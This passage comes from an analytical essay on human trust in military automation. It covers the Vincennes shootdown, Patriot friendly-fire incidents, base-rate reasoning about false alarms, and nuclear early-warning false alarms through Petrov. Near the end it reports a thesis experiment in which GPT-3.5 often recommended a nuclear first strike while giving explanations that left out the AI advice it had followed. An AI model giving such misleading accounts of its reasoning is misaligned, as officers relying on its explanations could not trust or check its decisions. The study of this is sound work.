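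A crew that learned from those challenges would expect the next suspicious contact to be military. But ships mainly challenge aircraft that already look threatening, so the challenges were not representative of the traffic as a whole, which included over 1,000 commercial flights a week. The investigation listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas for that day, at six departure times, whereas F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. A departing aircraft was therefore more likely, on those numbers alone, to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle made a fighter more likely than usual, but nobody could have calculated how much more likely at the time.

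### A descent that Aegis did not record

In the last minute a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The recordings show that it was climbing steadily, and Crist wrote that the petty officer's own console would have shown this too. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console directly in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as Commander Lustig and reports that he was faulted for inadequate verification. Rogers could not see the altitude for himself on the large screens because they could not display it live.

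Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator believed he was watching an F-14 attack, and an attacking F-14 would probably descend. Scenario fulfillment resembles the attention account of automation bias, in which people look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Here, though, the expectation came mostly from colleagues and intelligence reports.

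The investigation also suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which his listeners took for height, or simply confused the two figures on his console. The aircraft was then about 12 miles away and 12,000 feet up, so a call of "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have been misunderstood. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently.

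A mix-up over contact numbers may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship. A British ship soon reused 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the *Vincennes* briefly called up that aircraft's details, including a speed of 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its recorded speed was about 385. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Somebody could still have looked up the old number, but that would not explain a descent, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

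Some of what the crew remembered happened after the missiles hit. The air controller supervisor recalled a height of 7,800 feet at six miles. Flight 655 passed through that height 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell towards the sea. The ship's report that day gave the same height and described the aircraft as descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first announced that the aircraft was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

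The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending influenced a decision that took less than a minute, and they could only guess. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe, in his review of the investigation, thought it probably did not settle the question, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many.

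### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Two opposite accounts of the shootdown have become common. In the first, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. CSET comes close to this account by presenting the Aegis case as harm caused by a bias against automation. In the second, Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much to object. An article published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives this second account.

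The U.S. Department of Defense investigation supports neither. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement. Its radar operators couldn't tell how large a contact was. The ship's one automatic rule for labelling contacts as "assumed enemy" applied only to aircraft above 55,000 feet travelling faster than 1,150 knots, which excluded every airliner in the Gulf.

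Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude, speed, course and Mode III code. Together these suggested an airliner, but none of them proved it, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. The crew therefore had no identification from Aegis to reject. As far as anyone can establish, they also did not knowingly disregard the readings that showed the aircraft climbing. Algorithm aversion is a poor name for their mistake, because an officer can fail to look at a reading without having decided to distrust it.

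The equipment still contributed, because an operator could easily attribute a reply to the wrong aircraft and the large screens did not show altitude. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders feared the shootdown would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the investigation blamed the crew. This is a reason for caution about a Navy admiral's finding that Aegis had worked excellently. However, crew members on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing and replying in Mode III, which supports the recorded climb. It remains unknown what Rogers and his closest advisers had selected on their own consoles, because investigators could not recover that data.

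On the *Sides*, one crew member thought the contact was a regular Iranian passenger flight. He said he told a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer who had noticed the aircraft climbing told Rogers that it was possibly an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. The people who judged the situation correctly had no better equipment than those who got it wrong. The crew of the *Sides* had an easier task, however, because the aircraft was not heading for their ship and they were not in the gun battle.

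Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer. He recommended showing aircraft altitude on the large screens and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft, and he asked for research into stress among crews of highly computerised warships. In 1990 the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, in which psychologists studied teams in simulated control rooms. It led to training in which crews review their communication after an exercise, and to prototype displays that set out the evidence for and against each explanation of a contact. On the *Vincennes*, such a display could have shown the aircraft's steady climb next to the single Mode II reply.

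### Patriot and its automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) recounts the history of the choice between these modes in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

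A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the rules for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could operate with little human control because few harmless objects would be at that altitude and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley found in early studies that its rules were too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance telling crews not to use automatic mode.

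In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too quickly for a person to manage each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. He writes that the Army came home overconfident about the system, then reduced crews' training and experience while continuing to rely on automatic mode. In 1992 he warned of trouble in an unpublished paper, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

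Patriot's worst failure in that war was a missile it did not fire. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, cites a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office that traced the failure to a software problem. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 of a second with every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

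100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud moving at about 1,700 metres a second travels nearly 600 metres in that time. The Patriot system searched the wrong part of the sky, failed to find the missile and dropped the contact. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

If this failure lowered trust in Patriot, little sign of it remained by 2003. Hawley describes an Army that taught its crews to trust the system without question. The Dhahran fault had a specific cause and was quickly repaired, so officers could consider the problem solved. It was also a failure to fire, and someone who remembered the 28 soldiers killed by a Scud that Patriot failed to engage might want the system to fire more readily. This is partly speculation. Nobody appears to have measured crews' trust between the two wars, and Hawley's account may be coloured by the Army having ignored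 his advice.

### Three incidents in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the invasion of Iraq. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly succeeded each time. Patriot units were also involved in three "friendly fire" incidents, in which three aircrew died. The panel often lacked the data to establish exact causes, and the public record contains too little detail for a timeline like the one for the *Vincennes*.

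In the first days of the war, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore believed their battery was under attack, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the aircraft. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

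Soon afterwards an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy missile site and hit its radar, but killed nobody.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, but it was a false contact produced by interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

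The interceptor flew towards the false contact and, as designed, switched on its own seeker to find the target. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Patriot could not fire while the launchers were on standby, but once they were ready it could fire without further approval. The commanders' safeguard had removed the stage at which a person could get ready and then decide whether to fire.

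An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, reasoning that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says training consisted largely of "rote drills", which prepared crews to carry out procedures but not to question a classification.

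### Why most alarms can be false

During the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board reviewed, friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to engage nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a small rate of misclassification can make most "hostile" labels wrong.

Let *F* be the number of friendly flights and *f* the chance that the system labels any one of them hostile. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles and *h* the chance that it correctly labels one. Then

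share of hostile labels that are false = *F* × *f* ÷ (*F* × *f* + *M* × *h*)

The next table uses the official figures for *F* and *M*. It assumes that the system recognises every missile, so *h* is 1. The misclassification rates are invented.

| Friendly flights labelled hostile | False labels | True labels | Share of labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82 percent |
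| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4 percent |

A system that correctly identifies 999 out of 1,000 friendly flights would still be wrong four times out of five when it reports an enemy. For its hostile labels to be right more often than wrong, it would have to misidentify fewer than about one friendly flight in 4,600.

Patriot's actual record fits the same pattern. Crews fired on nine real missiles and made two mistaken engagements, so about 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes, even though two mistakes in 41,000 flights is only about one in 20,000. The number of false labels that crews noticed and rejected isn't public, so the share of labels that were false may have been much higher than 18 percent.

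The number of sorties is also a crude measure of how often Patriot could have made an error. Many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several of the roughly 60 in the region. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 after detecting a false contact, not after misidentifying the aircraft, so a full calculation would also need a separate rate for false contacts.

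An operator could watch the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly and still have little evidence of how far to trust it on the rare occasion when it reports a missile, because it labelled almost all of those aircraft friendly. She could reasonably conclude from this experience that the system is very accurate, but that accuracy may not extend to its missile reports.

In a heavier attack, with 1,000 enemy missiles instead of nine and one friendly flight in 1,000 misclassified, only 4 percent of hostile labels would be false. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automatic defences would have made more sense in Iraq under heavy missile attack, but that the coalition soon controlled the air and the batteries mostly detected allied aircraft.

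Even when most alarms are false, it can be right to fire. If a missile left alone would kill ten people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds one in six. Those numbers are invented too, but commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads and could remember Dhahran. The calculation supports a second check when there is time for one, but it isn't enough on its own to blame a crew that had a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them.

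### How the Army and Navy used automation

CSET compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how organisations can build automation bias into their procedures. It describes the Army as biased "towards the system" and the Navy as biased "towards the human". Its main lesson is that two organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification.

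The two systems' operating modes support this contrast. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as almost all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. On the *Vincennes*, automatic rules alerted the crew to approaching aircraft and sent regular IFF queries, but only the captain, Rogers, and his tactical action officer could authorise firing, and Rogers had to turn a key. One of the ship's short-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, an intermediate arrangement like the one Patriot commanders tried to improvise with their launchers.

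The contrast in training is less clear. The *Vincennes* had high readiness ratings but missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it left for the region early. In another exercise, near the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among ordinary traffic. They relied mainly on Mode IV, a coded reply that only friendly forces can give. That method could not prepare them to tell an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, since neither would give the reply. Fogarty recommended live exercises in which some drones fly like airliners. Fifteen years later the Army left a similar gap by drilling its Patriot crews much more on enemy missiles than on false alarms.

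The Navy's greater reliance on human judgement did not prevent the shootdown of Flight 655. CSET accepts that good organisational measures cannot prevent every mishap, especially when people are under stress. The comparison also rests on very few accidents, which happened in different wars and with different air traffic. A cruiser has its captain in the control room, whereas a Patriot battery, according to the Defense Science Board, could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion. These differences could explain some of the apparent difference in culture.

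### Trust compared with other causes

The Defense Science Board listed three shortcomings behind the Patriot incidents, and only the third concerned trust. The first was that Mode IV, the system for identifying friendly aircraft, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it already had in many training exercises. The second was the poor exchange of information between Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft. The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. If identification and information sharing had worked, the crews' trust might have done no harm.

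This argument is strong for the Tornado. A working transponder, or a reliable link to somebody who knew where the aircraft was, would probably have prevented the shot. Better IFF would have done much less for the F/A-18, because the system had reported a ballistic missile where there was nothing, and neither a missile nor empty sky replies to an IFF query. Simple over-trust does not explain the F/A-18 case well either. Commanders had already begun to doubt the system and had added a safeguard, but the tactical director misunderstood what his order would do.

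Rules of engagement also influenced the decisions to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired under a rule that permitted self-defence. In the Gulf, a standing instruction classed every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" until someone showed otherwise, and Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown. American commanders had also told captains, after an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, that they need not wait for the other side to fire first. Even a crew that trusted Aegis exactly as much as it deserved would still have had to prove within a few minutes that Flight 655 was harmless, without an answer from the pilots.

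Ding looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software, using both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns as cases. Several details fit his argument, such as the missing height on the large screens, the IFF display that did not follow its target and the lack of a useful setting between automatic and off. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start, then moves through development and testing in an order that is hard to reverse. Explanations based on design and trust are compatible, because a console that makes checking slow or confusing gives its operators a reason to accept the first answer they hear.

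Changes the Army made after 2003 partly test the trust explanation. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He blames short training and the Army's habit of moving people on before they become experts. His explanation suggests that crews who know a system can fail also need enough experience to recognise when it is failing.

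The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations in the field, reacted more drastically after the F/A-18 shootdown, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept.

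## Nuclear warning: false alarms from 1960 to 1983

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at another country, so every warning of such an attack has been false. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had nine real missiles among their alarms. Officers who watch for nuclear attack have had a few minutes each time to decide whether the alarm was real.

By the late 1970s the United States watched for an attack with satellites, which detected the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground, which then tracked the missiles. Most of the data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers passed the results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

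Duty officers discussed doubtful data in telephone conferences. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week. Four of the incidents led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever called the final stage, a "missile attack conference" with the president.

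### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In October 1960 an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, mentions the alarm only briefly and adds that people soon understood it was false. Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' warning.

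A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about a thirtieth of a second, while one from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds. A radar that sends out regular pulses can match the moon's echo with a more recent pulse and show the moon at a distance where a missile might be.

The station had just gone into service, so nobody had much experience of its mistakes. Retellings usually add that officers doubted the warning because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. He was there that month, but it is hard to know how much this influenced anyone at the time.

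### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, had every sign of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The data came from a simulated attack that engineers were using to test NORAD's computers.

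Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained NORAD's false alarm to President Carter in a secret memo, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officials there saw that it did not match the display. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles.

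Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes from the first alarm to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

Accounts of what the nuclear forces did are harder to reconcile. Brown told Carter that the forces had not gone to a higher state of alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without any order to prepare. But Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert, which contradicts Brown. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, though he would have taken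 a considerable risk by misinforming him about something so many officers had witnessed.

Test software had "inexplicably" reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a test centre away from the mountain, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

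### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, where staff saw no sign of any missiles. The SAC controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared and then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Some time later, the Pentagon's screen showed missiles launched from submarines.

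NORAD constantly sent messages to test its communication lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for sending, and the sensors and the computers that analysed their data worked properly throughout.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

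The confusion continued after the error was recognised. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as was standard for such a conference, and took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), notes that some bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again, so the diagnosis was only probable.

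Until then NORAD could not see what its own computers were sending to other command posts. It added a display of these messages and software to check that they matched the data used to produce them. It also stopped using blank attack warnings to test the lines, and its commander began to release all outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. SAC's instruction resembles the one to "verify" that made no significant difference in Skitka's crew experiment, but NORAD had also removed some of the errors that officers would have had to catch.

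### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and later ran the CIA. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other system had detected a launch.

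Sources disagree about which alarm this was. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the story to 9 November 1979. Kimball gives 3 June 1980, as does Peter Rautenbach's report on AI and nuclear command for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm. But PBS puts that alarm shortly before nine in the morning, when Brzezinski is unlikely to have been in bed. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and a chip that turned zeros into 2s could easily have produced the number 2,200. A later National Security Archive release also quotes Odom on the June conference call, saying he "monitored the call last night" and found it "eerie".

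June therefore seems more likely, and the retelling probably gave the wrong cause. Odom could have confused it with other alarms. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a Pentagon call to him on 3 October 1979 about a missile off the coast of Oregon. His memo from that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), records that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence". The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

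### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that received data from Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Oko reported five incoming Minuteman missiles, with its highest level of confidence. The usual explanation is that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

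The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Soviet radar could not have detected them until they rose above the horizon, so Petrov could not wait for radar to confirm the attack before he reported to his superiors. He reported the warning as a false alarm. According to Rautenbach, Petrov had doubts about the system's accuracy and thought five missiles were far too few for an American first strike. The Soviet Union had declared Oko operational only the year before.

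Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. War was possible, but Petrov's job was to report the warning, and other people would then have had to believe it and decide to retaliate.

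### What made people doubt the warnings

Four explanations are possible: the system was new, it had known faults, other sensors contradicted it, or the attack itself looked implausible. Newness doesn't distinguish the cases, because all three systems were fairly new. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD began using the computer system behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms only in 1979.

| Alarm | Did other sensors contradict it? | Did the attack look implausible? |
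|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Unclear | Yes, if Khrushchev's visit influenced anyone |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Yes, within about a minute | No |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Yes, within minutes | Yes, the numbers changed at random |
| Oko, September 1983 | Not in time | Yes, there were only five missiles |

The system's newness may also have contributed to the alarms, because engineers had not yet found all the faults. NORAD's computers also had many known weaknesses. In 1978, GAO reported that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were too small for the job, which forced it to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements. Yet neither Brown nor the Air Force personnel who spoke to the senators gave the system's newness or its poor record as a reason for doubting the warnings.

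The November alarm is the best evidence that separate sensors matter, because the attack on the screen was as large as a real one might have been. Officers judging by size alone would have had good reason to believe it. Petrov had no radar evidence, so he had to rely much more on what he knew about American strategy and his own system.

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should count:

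odds of an attack afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and working satellites would miss 1% of real attacks and show nothing in 99% of computer faults. If the satellites show nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose an officer has no second sensor but sees only five missiles. If 5% of real attacks would begin that small, and 80% of false alarms would look that small, the chance falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16,000.

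An enemy can weaken the second kind of evidence by starting with a small attack. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so a small first wave would not have been absurd. If half of all real attacks began with five missiles, Petrov's chance of being wrong in this example would rise tenfold, to about 1 in 1,600. Hiding hundreds of launches from working satellites would be much harder.

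The order in which sensors should detect an attack also helps people judge whether a warning is real. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski about a computer error in a radar near the end of the warning sequence. An attack had seemed very unlikely "from the beginning" because other sensors should have detected the missiles before that radar did.

### Why these cases do not show that distrust is safe

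An officer who dismissed every warning of nuclear attack since 1960 without examining it would have been right every time. Because the record contains no real attacks, nobody can use it to estimate how often sceptical officers would miss one. The record is also selective, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to study it.

Hart and Goldwater praised the officers of June 1980 but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The officers would have been searching for a fault as the missiles approached. Frequent false alarms can also produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often to later alarms. Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

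Strategic Air Command (SAC) could act on a warning without fully trusting it by starting its bombers' engines. This saved time if the attack was real, and the crews could switch the engines off if it wasn't. The precaution was also dangerous, because the other side might see it. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Telling SAC's officers to compare the data before starting the engines made needless alerts less likely, but it would delay the response to a real attack.

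Senators and auditors drew different conclusions from the same events. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. GAO testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were thinking of a nuclear launch, which would have required many more decisions, while a "premature reaction" could mean something much smaller.

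Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, between the November and June alarms, a Soviet submarine exercise included four missile launches from the Kuril Islands, and one missile at first looked as if it might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, officers who checked the satellites would have found genuine launches.

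### Experiments with an AI adviser

For the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position somewhat like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

Tao gave one group only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The "robust" AI's assessments were reasonable in all four, while the "brittle" AI once gave an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but both AIs' assessments put the chance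 of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8 percent |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1 percent |
| AI that had not failed | 31.4 percent |

If all 113 people are included, these percentages can only mean 3 of 34, 4 of 44 and 11 of 35 people. The main result therefore depends on about eight extra people choosing to launch. People with the robust AI also gave higher estimates of the risk, so they seem to have partly believed the advice as well as obeyed it.

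A single bad failure during practice brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. This agrees with Bahner and colleagues' finding that people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. But the fifth crisis tested only a wrong warning, so it could not show whether the people who had seen the AI fail would also have rejected a correct one.

Tao also ran the survey on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, ten times each per condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the robust AI, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming, which would have misled an officer who asked for its reasons.

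Ordinary survey participants are a poor guide to how nuclear commanders would behave, and 68 percent of these participants reported no significant relevant expertise. They faced only one test crisis. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring as they would to any adviser with a good record. Real officers might be more careful because so much is at stake, or less careful because they would have had months or years of good advice instead of four rounds.

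### Whether AI would make warning safer

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, considers a long record of good performance one of the main dangers of an AI warning system. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports his January 2025 debate with Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official. Neither wanted AI to decide on a launch. Scharre argued that nobody has the data to train a warning system for nuclear war. Such a system might predict correctly throughout peacetime, leading officers to stop thinking for themselves, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training.

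A good record can prove little about a warning system's error rate. After *n* trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. A thousand days without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of about one a year. That limit applies only to days like those already observed, which may not include a serious crisis. The record sets no limit on the rate of missed attacks, because there have been no attacks to detect.

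Scharre also said that AI cannot adapt to new situations while humans can, which is a broader claim than his argument needs. No officer has experienced a nuclear attack either, and there is no record of how a warning system performs in an unprecedented situation for those relying on it to consult.

Mineiro argued that AI would save time. A missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and each minute spent working out what is happening leaves the president one minute less to decide. Rautenbach adds that machine learning could make radars better at telling missiles from other objects, which might reduce false alarms, and that it would not get tired or bored. But he worries that people would gradually hand their judgement over to it, and he thinks human weakness helped prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

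Better recognition of missiles might have prevented the alarms caused by the moon and by sunlight on clouds. It would not have prevented those caused by the test data and the faulty chip, because NORAD's sensors were working correctly both times. Fewer false alarms would give officers less practice at recognising them, so the gain depends on how much less carefully they check, as in the earlier example of a better aid that lets more errors through.

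Horowitz thinks both sides could be right at different times. People tend to expect too much of a technology when it is new, and may later trust it less than it deserves. He argues that the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to strike back. A confident state can wait while its officers check a warning, but one that fears losing everything in the first strike has more reason to automate its warning system and act quickly.

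Soviet history gives Horowitz's argument some support. Fear of an American strike on its leaders led the Soviet Union to develop Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The American record supports the argument less well, because US planners made launching under attack an established option in the late 1970s even though the country had missile submarines that were very hard to find. Horowitz writes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect nuclear risk.

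He also thinks armed forces have strong reasons to be cautious, since they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of them. Official statements support his point about control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States set out similar principles in a joint paper that July. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

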